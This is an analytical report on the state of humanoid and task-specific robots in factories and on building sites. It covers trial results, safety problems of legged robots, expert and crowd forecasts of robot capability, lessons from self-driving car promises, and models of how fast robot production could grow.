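It isn't clear whether the 1,000 hours is a total or applies to each robot. If it is a total, each robot worked for about 67 hours in the year, or 16 minutes per working day. If each robot ran for 1,000 hours and no part went through more than one robot, each handled only four parts an hour. On the most favourable reading, every part passed through all 15 stations, and each robot loaded one part a minute for 1,000 hours. But the robots handle more than ten types of part, so it seems unlikely that every type followed the same route.

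If each part had to be loaded only once, one skilled worker could have loaded all 60,000 in 250 hours, or about six weeks. ZhaoFeng's robots have proved reliable at the job, but their output so far is probably too low to show that they can replace 15 workers.

UBTech, another Chinese maker, says its Walker S2 achieves 30 to 50% of a human worker's productivity and that it aims to reach 80% by 2027, according to Jacobs, in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. ZhaoFeng's 15 seconds against 37.5 gives a similar figure for speed, 40%. At 50% a robot needs 16 hours to match a person's eight-hour shift, and at 80% it needs ten. At 30% it would need almost 27 hours, so it couldn't match the shift even by running all day.

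Reaching 80% at ZhaoFeng would require cutting the cycle to about 19 seconds, half the present time. The company is aiming for 15 seconds. The Walker S2 also needs a person to change its hands or tools between tasks, which a measurement on one task would not show.

Nexithon Technologies reports that, in a recent trial, PIABOT's G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error and cut the cycle time for a seat-belt part from 18 seconds to 12.9. By the 3/n rule, its true failure rate on that task is probably below 0.13%. An eight-hour trial can't show whether the robot would sustain this performance for months.

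### Heat and months of training

Speakers at the Stuttgart conference in September gave a less flattering view of factory humanoids, partly because several of them were customers. Arcelik-LG, which makes air conditioners, had a humanoid pick up rubber parts and place them on cardboard. According to Forberg, it succeeded 85% of the time at 12 seconds per part. Its longest run was 30 minutes because it overheated. At that rate, it would have attempted 150 parts in that run and failed on about 22. The project took around four months.

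Renault and the robot maker Wandercraft also have trouble with their robot overheating after two to three hours of heavy lifting. They want it to handle tyres weighing 13 to 15 kilograms, which an operator now lifts at a rate of four a minute. Sorting metal parts into kits has gone worse because the dexterous hands they tried broke within days. They still plan to have 350 robots in Renault's plants by the end of 2027.

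Renault needs to be able to teach its robot an industrial operation in days or weeks, but this takes six months. That weakens the main argument for humanoids at a company like ZhaoFeng, where a line changes every three months and a robot that takes six to learn a new job is no use. Recording demonstrations is only a small part of the work. Boston Dynamics says that five to ten hours of examples are enough to train a policy for its Atlas humanoid. Most of the remaining time presumably goes to fitting the robot to the line and dealing with rare failures.

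*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) gives examples of those failures. The robot had a minute to take each bag of accessories from a pile and push it into a product box. Common failures included grasping two bags at once, leaving a bag half inserted, and leaving its contents on top of the product. The policy also failed to detect small accessories when they were hidden under the instruction manual.

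Large carmakers mostly use humanoids to sort and carry parts. BMW has tested Figure's robot at its plant in South Carolina, where it moves components from containers into trolleys. A BMW vice president said in August 2026 that such robots were still slower than people, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. Mercedes is testing Apptronik's robots, and Hyundai plans to use Atlas to put parts in order for assembly workers.

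André Scholz of Siemens would rule out most such uses. He thinks a humanoid makes sense only if the job is valuable and repeatable, the surroundings are predictable, the robot has to move around, and wheels won't work. He also wants 95% uptime, or at most one hour of stoppages in a 20-hour day, so that a robot pays for itself in two to three years.

### AGIBOT's measure of useful work

Robot makers usually publish the number of machines they have shipped. In October 2026 AGIBOT proposed a measure called the Worken, or effective intelligent work hour, which PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* describes. It is

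W = N × h × e

where N is the number of active robots, h the hours each works autonomously, and e its output divided by a benchmark for the task. Fifteen robots working 20 hours a day at 40% of human output would earn 15 × 20 × 0.4 = 120 Workens, the same as 15 people working eight hours each at full speed.

This measure is better than counting shipments, because unused robots add nothing to the score, but it leaves out cost. Ten robots working at human speed score the same as 100 robots working at a tenth of that speed for the same hours, although the 100 may cost ten times as much to buy. It also leaves out the people who repair the robots, reload them and clear up their mistakes, so a company could double its score by hiring enough helpers to keep its robots running twice as long.

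A robot's e also depends heavily on who sets the benchmark. A robot that takes 37.5 seconds has an e of 40% against a skilled worker's 15 seconds, but 107% against a benchmark of 40 seconds. The Worken would be much more useful if companies published the benchmark, the human hours and the cost per finished part with it.

### Tool work on building sites

Robots have used drills and similar tools on building sites for years, but most of these robots are made for a single job. Hilti's Jaibot drills holes in ceilings. A worker drives it to the right area by remote control, and it finds where to drill each hole using the digital building plan and a surveying instrument on the floor. Schindler's R.I.S.E climbs lift shafts and drills the holes for anchor bolts.

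These machines avoid the hardest part of tool use, which is holding the tool. Their drill is fixed to the arm, so it can't twist out of a grip, and the robot never has to pick it up or work out how to hold it. The hole's position comes from a drawing. If the drawing is wrong or the bit hits a steel bar, a person has to decide what to do.

Bricklaying machines simplify the work in other ways. SAM100, from the American company Construction Robotics, spreads mortar and lays bricks along a straight wall while a mason does the corners and tidies the joints. The Australian Hadrian X lays large blocks from a long boom on a truck and uses adhesive instead of mortar. After people hang drywall, Canvas's robot sprays filler over the joints and sands it smooth. Rosendin uses a robot to lift solar panels off the driverless carriers that bring them along the row.

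So a robot can be useful with a tool long before it has a carpenter's general skill. But each machine does only one part of one trade, and somebody has to move it, supply it and finish the edges. A contractor can justify that for 5,000 identical ceiling holes but not for a single kitchen.

General-purpose robots are much further behind. According to Construction Briefing's *What useful jobs can robots perform on sites*, the consulting firm McKinsey rates their ability to pick up and place objects on building sites as high, but their ability to direct small tools, large instruments or flexible items such as cables as low. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they agree with the laboratory results, in which robots did well with rigid objects and had hardly been tested with the tools of the building trades.

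### Legged robots near people

A wheeled robot can usually make itself safe by cutting power to its motors and locking its brakes. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so it falls if the power fails. Locking its joints in the middle of a step won't keep it upright either.

Digit 5, which Agility presented in September 2026, weighs 129 kilograms and is 1.81 metres tall, according to Clubic's *Agility dévoile Digit 5*. If it toppled like a rigid pole, its head would reach the floor at a speed of about

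v = √(3gL)

where L is its height and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. That comes to 7.3 metres a second, or 26 kilometres an hour. A real robot would partly crumple and might fall more slowly, but it could also be holding a 20-kilogram crate.

Agility has so far kept Digit 4 behind barriers, but Digit 5 is meant to work without them. When Digit 5's sensors detect a person nearby, it can walk around the person, stop or sit down. An independent safety controller triggers the response if the person comes dangerously close. Sitting is the safest option because a seated robot can lose power without falling far. But the robot needs working motors until it is seated, so a sudden failure in one leg remains a problem.

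The rule for placing safety sensors, S = KT + C, gives the distance a robot needs to sit down safely when somebody approaches. Suppose the robot takes three seconds to detect a person and sit down, and could hit anything within 2.2 metres if it fell with its arms stretched out. A person walks 4.8 metres in three seconds, so the robot has to react when the person is still seven metres away. In a busy warehouse, it would spend much of the day sitting. A robot that only stops can react later, but it is then still standing under its own power next to somebody.

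Renault currently uses a laser-scanned boundary that freezes the robot when a person crosses it. Collisions are a danger even if the robot keeps its balance. Fraunhofer IPA measured how hard four robots hit, including three humanoid models and AgiBot's G2, and almost all the results ranged from yellow to red. Under European standards, Unitree's 50-kilogram G1 may not work in the mode that relies on limited force to keep people safe. The international standard for robots that have to balance, ISO 25785-1, is still in preparation.

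Wheels remove much of this risk. Three speakers in Stuttgart recommended wheels for most factory work, where floors are flat and routes are predictable. General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs.

Engineers from Porsche Engineering argued at the same conference that humanoids need a safety record measured in working hours, as driverless cars need one measured in miles. Agility's 65,000 hours would be a modest start. Even if nobody had been hurt in that time, the true rate could still be as high as one injury in about 21,700 hours, or one in 11 years of full-time work. The robots also worked apart from people, so the record is weak evidence of how safe they will be without barriers.

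## Forecasts, and how earlier ones turned out

Many well-known forecasts about AI leave out physical work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a standing panel of experts surveyed in April and May predicted when artificial general intelligence would exist, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a middle estimate of 2050 if it happens. A system could meet that definition without being able to do physical work, so forecasts about physical skill have to come from other sources.

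### Surveys and prediction platforms

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) included robots in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Respondents imagined a panel of experts voting at the end of 2030 on which of three scenarios best matched the AI of that time, and gave the probability that each scenario would get the most votes. A machine counts as having a capability only if it can do the task about as cheaply and reliably as a person who does it for a living.

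| Scenario for 2030 | What robots can do | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, more slowly than most people and with occasional help; do specific, repetitive factory tasks | 38.6% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Moderate | Do the same chores in any US home as fast and reliably as most people, without help; switch between factory tasks without much reprogramming | 47.4% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
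| Rapid | Work in any home in the world and fix plumbing faults they come across; do the factory tasks that need the most dexterity | 14.0% | 12.6% | 18.1% |

The economists gave 61% to the moderate and rapid scenarios together, but that is not the probability of a robot that loads any dishwasher, because each scenario also describes progress in research, problem-solving, creativity and agency, and respondents had to choose one scenario for all five areas. These areas are already progressing at different rates. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, yet in 2026 AI proved dozens of esoteric theorems, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). Today's best robots still fit the slow scenario fairly well, in which robots are slower than people and need a consistent setting. A panel in 2030 could easily vote for rapid progress because of advances in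 research alone.

Karger and colleagues also asked a narrower question, which is a better yardstick: whether a household robot will be on sale by the end of 2030 that does at least four of five chores as well as the median person, in more than 99% of attempts. The chores are filling and emptying the dishwasher, doing the laundry from hamper to wardrobe, unloading groceries, cooking basic meals and vacuuming. In September 2026, Figure's robots failed 44% of their trials in unfamiliar homes, on easier tasks than most of these. For that failure rate to fall to 1% by the end of 2030, it would have to halve about every nine months. METR's software horizons have recently doubled about every four months, which in the simple model of compounding errors means the failure rate halved as often. The horizon of Tesla's driver assistance took 20 months to double. The required pace is therefore slower than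 recent progress in software but more than twice as fast as progress in driving.

Forecasters on Metaculus are confident about a much easier target. In July 2026, 112 of them put the chance at 74% that a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. The forecasters point out that several humanoids already cost less than that, and two start-ups say their models can learn from a single video. Some of the forecasters' doubt is about how Metaculus will interpret its criteria. The question sets no standard for how well the robot must do the tasks, so a robot that learned to open a zip and managed it 59% of the time might qualify. The forecast is therefore weak evidence about skilled work.

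Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers* is closer to the economic result. Only 31 forecasters had predicted how US employment in those jobs will compare with 2025. The professional forecasters quoted in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, which covers 2027, 2030 and 2035, disagree about how soon robots will matter. Nathan Metzger thinks it is almost inevitable that several companies will be selling competent general-purpose robot warehouse workers before 2030. Ľuboš Saloky calls humanoids experimental because of their energy use, speed, cost and dexterity, though he sees almost unlimited potential later. Yann Riviere points out that replacing seven million workers would take many robots, however capable they are. Employment is also an indirect measure of what robots can do, because a boom in deliveries could raise it even while robots did a growing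 share of the lifting.

A forecast about driverless taxis shows where experts and a professional forecaster part ways on physical technology. In the first wave of its expert panel, in the summer of 2025, the institute asked what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. The share in the last quarter of 2024 was 0.27%. If it grows by a factor g each year, after n years it is

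share = 0.27% × gⁿ

The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027, which means tripling every year. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, expected 2.2%, which means doubling every year. Three more doublings give his 17.3% for 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says he gave more weight to factories, capital and city-by-city regulation. He compares ability to a battery that charges faster than it can discharge. He also notes that a year without growth, for instance after a bad accident, would change his forecast dramatically. On his assumptions, it would halve every later figure.

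### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, the journalist behind Understanding AI, discuss when AI systems could keep themselves going and increase in number if every human died. The machines would have to run the mines, power stations and chip factories, repair everything and build more of it. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not that AI systems will be able to do this within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of never happening.

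Cotra thinks software limits robots more than hardware does, as she thinks it did for self-driving cars. Companies already build thousands of humanoids, so better control software would have robots to run on from the start. She expects that software to become general, as language models did. Developers automated chess and arithmetic with special-purpose programs, but language models learned to code, write essays and converse at about the same time, from very broad training data. There is also a financial incentive to build such robots, because AI companies want more chips than factories can make. Cotra allows for a route without humanoids, in which very intelligent systems invent small, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

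Lee thinks that things in the physical world always take longer than expected. Six years before the interview, he visited Starship, whose sidewalk robots carry lunches at four miles an hour, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The robots worked, and the company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects reliability, maintenance labour and thin profits. He also doubts today's robot bodies, because a prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two and need repair within days, while a human body can work for decades.

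Lee also expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job and keep paying a person for the rest, because for most tasks a simple machine bolted to the floor is cheaper than a humanoid, provided that a person brings it the parts. The remaining work would be scattered across mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces around the world. Much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory is also in the heads of its staff rather than in textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is so profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the rest by trial and error.

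Lee and Cotra agree on more than their dates suggest. Lee accepts that production grows fairly predictably once someone has a good robot. If makers built 10,000 good humanoids in the first year and doubled output every year, and none wore out, the total would pass 100 million after a little over 13 years and a billion after nearly 17. Lee thinks at least 100 million are necessary. Even with a good design available today, it would be hard to meet Cotra's date with humanoids alone unless far fewer were enough.

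Lee's 50-year forecast does not apply to ordinary skilled work. A machine that dug 95% of a trench and left the digging around the gas pipe to a person would greatly change a contractor's work but would not count towards this milestone. He thinks a society in which AI makes the decisions and people with earpieces do the remaining manual work could be possible a decade or more earlier.

Cotra and Lee both say what would change their minds over the next two or three years. Cotra would push her date back if general-purpose robot control stagnated. It hasn't so far. In 2026 robots started to work in homes they had never been in and to copy a movement from one demonstration. Lee is watching the number, cost and repairability of humanoids, and says a rapid rise in cheap, reliable ones would prove him wrong even if their hands were poor. Results in 2026 were less encouraging on that measure. Renault's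 dexterous hands broke within days, and GXO has yet to earn a return on its humanoids.

### Roboticists and company leaders

Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that five years was a good median estimate for when a robot could run a household by itself. He expects robots to become useful in narrower jobs well before that and to improve by learning from the work, so the date depends on when that learning begins. He also argued that robots have advantages that self-driving cars lacked in 2009, because models now have some common sense about the world and a robot that drops a shirt can pick it up, which lets it practise on real work without fatal accidents. Levine has a commercial interest in the technology, but he also leads some of the best experiments in the field.

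Brooks predicts nearly the reverse for the ten years to January 2036. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he expects the dexterity of robots in actual use to "remain pathetic compared to human hands", though he says it may improve markedly. He also predicts that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous for people to be near unless somebody invents new kinds of mechanism. He has commercial interests too, since his company Robust.AI sells wheeled warehouse robots.

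The two predictions overlap less than they seem to, because a robot with hands far worse than a person's could still run a household slowly. Pincer grippers have washed a pan and turned a key, which suggests as much. Brooks's claim about hands will be hard to score because nobody has defined "pathetic". His claim about safety is easier to check, and Agility's Digit 5, which is meant to work without barriers, may provide a test within a year or two.

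Company leaders have made both the boldest forecasts and some of the most cautious. Brooks cites the head of a humanoid company who expects the robots to be in 10% of US households, or around 13 million homes, by 2030. Brooks says no earlier technology, including mobile phones and the internet, has spread at anything like that rate. In January 2025 Elon Musk said he was confident that several thousand of Tesla's Optimus robots would be doing useful things by the end of the year. A year later he told investors that Tesla was not yet using them in its factories in a material way.

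Other leaders were much less optimistic at an industry summit in California in December 2025. Cosima du Pasquier, who runs the touch-sensing start-up Haptica Robotics, said that humanoids have "a very, very big hill to climb", Fortune (2025) reported. Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave Robotics compared them to Apple's Newton, a hand-held computer that was the right idea before the technology was ready. Such remarks deserve more weight than the optimistic ones, because the speakers lose money if customers believe them.

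A Chinese estimate gives separate dates for separate factory jobs, which is more useful than a single year for "humanoids". It puts humanoids at least eight years away from assembling wiring harnesses (the bundles of cable in a car), welding and painting. Cables bend unpredictably, while welding and painting need a steady hand along a precise path. Fixed arms have welded and painted car bodies for decades, so for those two jobs the estimate is mainly a reason for factory managers not to wait for humanoids.

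### Milestones that researchers dated in 2016

Some of researchers' forecasts for physical tasks are now old enough to check. In mid-2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. For each physical task, they asked around 30 of these people when it would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The table gives the median dates for a 50% chance of feasibility.

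| Task | Date predicted in 2016 | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop employee | Early 2022 | Late. One system succeeds with 95% of T-shirts and shorts but 75% of harder items |
| Assemble any Lego set from its instructions, without specialised hardware | Late 2024 | Late. No robot is known to have done it |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km through city streets, on two legs | Early 2028 | Done in effect by April 2026, about two years early |

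The running milestone was set at five kilometres. The robot that won the Beijing half marathon averaged about two minutes and 23 seconds a kilometre, a pace that would cover that distance in just under 12 minutes. The human record on a track is 12 minutes and 35 seconds. The robot needed some help from staff, but it ran more than four times the milestone distance.

Researchers were thus too optimistic about hands and too pessimistic about legs, a difference that averaging the three errors would hide. But three tasks are too few to show that the forecasts were badly calibrated. If each task had an even chance of being achieved by its median date, both of the tasks whose dates have passed would be late a quarter of the time, and more often if the same difficulty delays both. Lego might also be feasible in the survey's sense even if no laboratory has made the effort to demonstrate it. Laundry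 is the clearer miss, because several well-funded companies have been working on it for years. Rivière and Denain still rated it only as validated in the lab in February 2026, four years after the median date.

Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in 2023, with 2,778. The 2023 round added wiring a new house to the list of tasks. Respondents thought that both this and solving long-standing problems in mathematics would take more than ten years. Within about three years, AI was solving open problems in mathematics. But house wiring still looks a long way off, since robots struggle to connect flexible cables inside a computer case.

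Answers in the same surveys depended heavily on wording. In 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, down from 2060 in the survey a year earlier. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. An occupation is little more than a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is a reason not to put much trust in either date.

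Some old forecasts are too vague to score. Experts who answered a Pew Research Center survey about what robots would do to jobs by 2025 agreed almost unanimously that AI and robotics would make huge advances, but split evenly over how this would affect employment. Deloitte's 2020 forecast of slow growth in industrial robot sales can be scored. Annual sales have stayed at roughly 500,000 since 2021, and Deloitte says it was right, though the forecast concerned a mature product with known customers. It now thinks sales could reach a million a year by 2030.

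### Brooks's scorecard

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), written in mid-2026, he marked seven more as settled, some 18 months before their date. The table shows the ones closest to physical work.

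| Prediction | No earlier than | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Brooks counts it as correct, because Waymo can't go from ten cities to 50 in 2027 |
| A robot that helps old people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | He counts it as correct; nobody has reliably shown even one of the tasks |
| A deployed robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | 2028 | He counts it as correct, for lack of any plausible demonstration |
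| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | Not shown by the middle of 2026, he says |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 | Open; he expects them by 2040 |
| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere in part of one city | 2032 | Open by his standard, but Waymo arguably does it already |

Brooks looked like a pessimist in 2018 and now thinks he was slightly too optimistic overall. That is a good record after eight years of defending his dates in public, but it looks better than it is because few of his predictions give a latest date. "No earlier than 2028" is correct whether the robot arrives in 2028 or 2060. Anyone could give a distant earliest date for every technology and rarely be wrong, but that wouldn't help someone planning a factory. His predictions are most useful for identifying hype. The few that give a latest date have done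 less well. For example, he expected some big city to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, and now thinks that prediction is in grave danger of being wrong.

The score in the last row depends heavily on how "driverless" is defined. Brooks doesn't accept Waymo's cars as driverless in the sense people meant in 2018, because remote staff can advise them. To his credit, he relaxed this standard for the 50-city prediction, where doing so made his own claim harder to satisfy. Yet such a car still runs without an operator and gives passengers the ride they paid for. By that standard, his 2032 date was most of a decade too late.

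Brooks judged the two robot predictions for 2028 before the deadline because he had seen no real progress in eight of the ten years. This reasoning works for elder care, where a robot would need years of safety testing after the first good demonstration. It is riskier for skills, because the release of a single AI model can transform simple handling, as GPT-6 Astra's did. No one could have foreseen that from eight years without real progress. Brooks also complained that companies film their humanoids in fake homes with wide, clear walkways. That complaint was out of date within weeks, when Figure tested its robots in 30 real homes. The home prediction remains open, though, because the robots didn't have to deal with stairs or the usual mess.

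### The promises about self-driving cars

Optimism about cars peaked in 2015 and 2016, when companies started to name years.

| Who promised | What they promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | In mid-2026, Brooks wrote, Tesla's taxis all had a human driver on board or in a car behind |
| BMW, July 2016 | A fully self-driving car in production by 2021 | Its new electric car of 2021 still needed an attentive driver |
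| Ford, August 2016 | A car without steering wheel or pedals for ride services in 2021 | Ford stopped funding its self-driving partner, Argo AI, which closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Driverless cars made 0.27% of all US ride-hailing trips in late 2024 |

These were some of the best-informed people in the industry, and they were wrong by a wide margin. But the technology did arrive, so anyone who concluded in 2021 that it would never work was also wrong. Waymo's parent company let a blind man ride alone through Austin in October 2015. Five years later, Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. It now has robotaxis in 11 cities, 11 years after the Austin ride.

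Most of those years were spent on rare situations. Lee recalls that ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and that nobody could say how long it would take to reach 99.99%. That depended on many odd events, each of which seldom came up in testing. In one such event in 2023, one of General Motors' Cruise cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked down, and General Motors closed Cruise the following year.

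Human help turned out to be a permanent part of the service. Brooks counts three groups of helpers at Waymo: agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who advise the cars, and gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open, for around $20 each time. Such help costs little as long as the cars need it at different times. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests piled up until stationary cars blocked busy junctions.

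One person can in theory look after a hundred excavators or warehouse robots if each needs three minutes of help every five hours. But if a dust storm or a software fault stops all hundred at once, the last one waits almost five hours. The average intervention rate doesn't show this risk, so a site manager would also need to know how many machines are likely to fail together.

### Forecasts about software

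Recent forecasts about AI in general have usually underestimated progress instead. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off, AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they passed that level by July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

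Other forecasting records support his view. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it achieved one in July 2025. QOSHE's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) reported in its headline that the forecasters "were all wrong". On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that by early March her January forecast of METR's software time horizon for 2026 already seemed clearly too conservative. The institute's experts predicted this spring that the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, and METR measured one of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

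All of these are forecasts about software, test scores or sales. None of them required a machine to touch anything.

### Which record fits physical work

Todd's record may apply to robots because they can now run on the same general AI models whose progress forecasters underestimated. If Cotra is right that robots' brains are the bottleneck, anyone who underestimates the models will also underestimate the robots. Robots have already completed Holson's first list of household challenges, much sooner than he expected. People who now cite the failed promises of 2016 may be repeating the mistake superforecasters made about mathematics, when they relied on slow past progress just as the method changed.

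The argument for judging robot forecasts by the self-driving record is that self-driving cars are also machines that move among people and can break things. A robot folding shirts has to make each attempt in real time, and someone has to unfold the shirt before the next one, whereas a model can retry a proof a thousand times in an afternoon and use a proof checker to find an attempt that works. Better models also don't stop a robot's hands from breaking or its motors from overheating. Promises about laundry robots and Optimus were too optimistic, as were those about cars, and robot hands are already more than four years behind forecast.

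Todd's record is probably the better guide to when a robot will first do a task in a test, because that depends largely on the model and requires only modest reliability. Holson's challenges, for example, required just one successful run. The record from driving is probably the better guide to when a contractor can leave a machine alone for a week, which depends on rare failures, repairs, insurers and the people who respond when the machine needs help.

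The consequences of an error matter too. Levine's point about dropped shirts is strong for laundry, parcels and most picking, where a mistake wastes seconds and becomes training data. It applies only partly to a drill used on a ladder, and not to an excavator working next to a crew. For those tasks, self-driving cars are an uncomfortably close precedent. Bedrock's founders, who came from Waymo, have kept their machines within approved conditions, much as Waymo once kept to a few suburbs.

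Some physical machines have spread faster than robotaxis. Brooks admits that he failed to foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9, which had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, an increase of 38% a year. The number of driverless vehicles in China's open-pit coal mines more than doubled every year between 2020 and 2025. Both machines already worked when the growth began, and a few owners controlled the sites and had an obvious reason to want more. A robot that reliably unloads trailers could spread in the same way, but one that rewires old houses would probably spread more like robotaxis, because each house has a different owner and different wiring mistakes hidden in its walls.

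## Models of how fast robots could be built and put to work

A company that trains a better policy can copy it to every compatible robot within a day, at almost no cost, but building more robots takes much longer. Epoch AI estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If all of them had run a perfect warehouse policy for 20 hours a day, they would have done the work of about 40,000 people on eight-hour shifts, whereas the United States has about seven million labourers and movers.

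### Shipments of humanoids

City News Service puts Chinese humanoid shipments at about 18,000 in 2025 and expects 62,500 in 2026, about 3.5 times as many. If shipments grow by a factor g every year, the number of years it takes to get from s robots a year to S is

n = ln(S/s) / ln g

Output would have to grow 160-fold to go from 62,500 to ten million a year. This would take about four years if g stays at 3.5, and about seven if output doubles each year. The table gives times for other starting points and slower growth.

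| Growth each year | From 50,000 | From 62,500 | From 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| 2 times | 7.6 | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 1.5 times | 13.1 | 12.5 | 11.4 |

The starting number of robots matters much less than the growth rate, and estimates of it differ. IDC put worldwide humanoid shipments at about 18,000 in 2025, according to Jiemian News' *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025*. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, puts Chinese production that year at 12,800. For the first half of 2026, the research firm Counterpoint counted 22,000 humanoids worldwide, while a Chinese industry group counted over 40,000 from China alone, according to World Journal's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量* (2026).

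The groups presumably define "humanoid" differently. Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* describes a company that built 5,000 robots in two weeks this autumn, with prices starting at about $3,000. Counting such robots could add a lot to a year's total.

Neither growth rate is a forecast. The 62,500 is only an expectation. Counterpoint's count had reached about 38,000 by the end of September, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). By that count, makers would need to ship about 24,000 robots in the last quarter to reach 62,500, about 50% more than in the third. Growth of 3.5 times a year also can't last, because four years after reaching 10 million, factories would be making 1.5 billion robots a year.

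Most of today's buyers also don't want the robots for ordinary work. Entertainment, research, education and data collection accounted for over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, while manufacturing accounted for 13% and logistics 5%. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 robots in six months, and Counterpoint still describes most use there as proof of concept. Theme parks and laboratories will have all the robots they want long before sales reach 10 million a year. Companies that buy robots to record training data will stop buying them if the data don't lead to robots that others want to buy.

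Market researchers expect slower growth. IDC (2026) forecasts about 510,000 shipments in 2030, up from 50,000 in 2026, or growth of about 80% a year. Fortune (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Omdia of more than a million a year by the early 2030s. But such forecasts can go out of date within months. Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026) reports that the bank raised its forecast for Chinese shipments in 2026 from 14,000 in January to 28,000, and then to 50,000 by June.

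### Epoch AI's production study

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated how fast robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It assumed almost unlimited demand and money, with human engineers and managers running the expansion. The table gives its estimates for a jump in demand at the end of 2027.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Possible yearly rate by the end of 2030 |
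|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million the central estimate |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | About 8 years | No separate estimate |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | 150–600 million, a range that also covers drones |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, so that row is little guide to machines for skilled work. Epoch AI thinks a demand shock could cut the doubling time for arms and other mature types of robot to between 10 and 16 months. Three years of growth at that rate would take arms from 570,000 a year to between 2.7 million and 7 million.

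Epoch AI looked at how production grew in six cases where war suddenly raised demand. American fighter production, for example, multiplied by 1.25 each year before the Second World War and by 2.8 each year during it, so its yearly growth factor became about 2.2 times as large. In the most comparable cases, the factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. Four-legged robots now double every ten months, which is a yearly growth factor of 2.3. If that factor increased by as much, it would reach 3.2 to 5.1, and they would double about every five to seven months.

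For humanoids, this method gives 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030, well above the estimate in the table. The result depends heavily on which cases count as comparable. The growth factor rose only 1.2 times for small attack drones during the war in Ukraine, but more than 4.6 times for American synthetic rubber.

Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Epoch AI thinks building a robot factory in China would take six to nine months if cost were not a constraint, and over two years in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months, so it could save more than a year compared with building a new one there.

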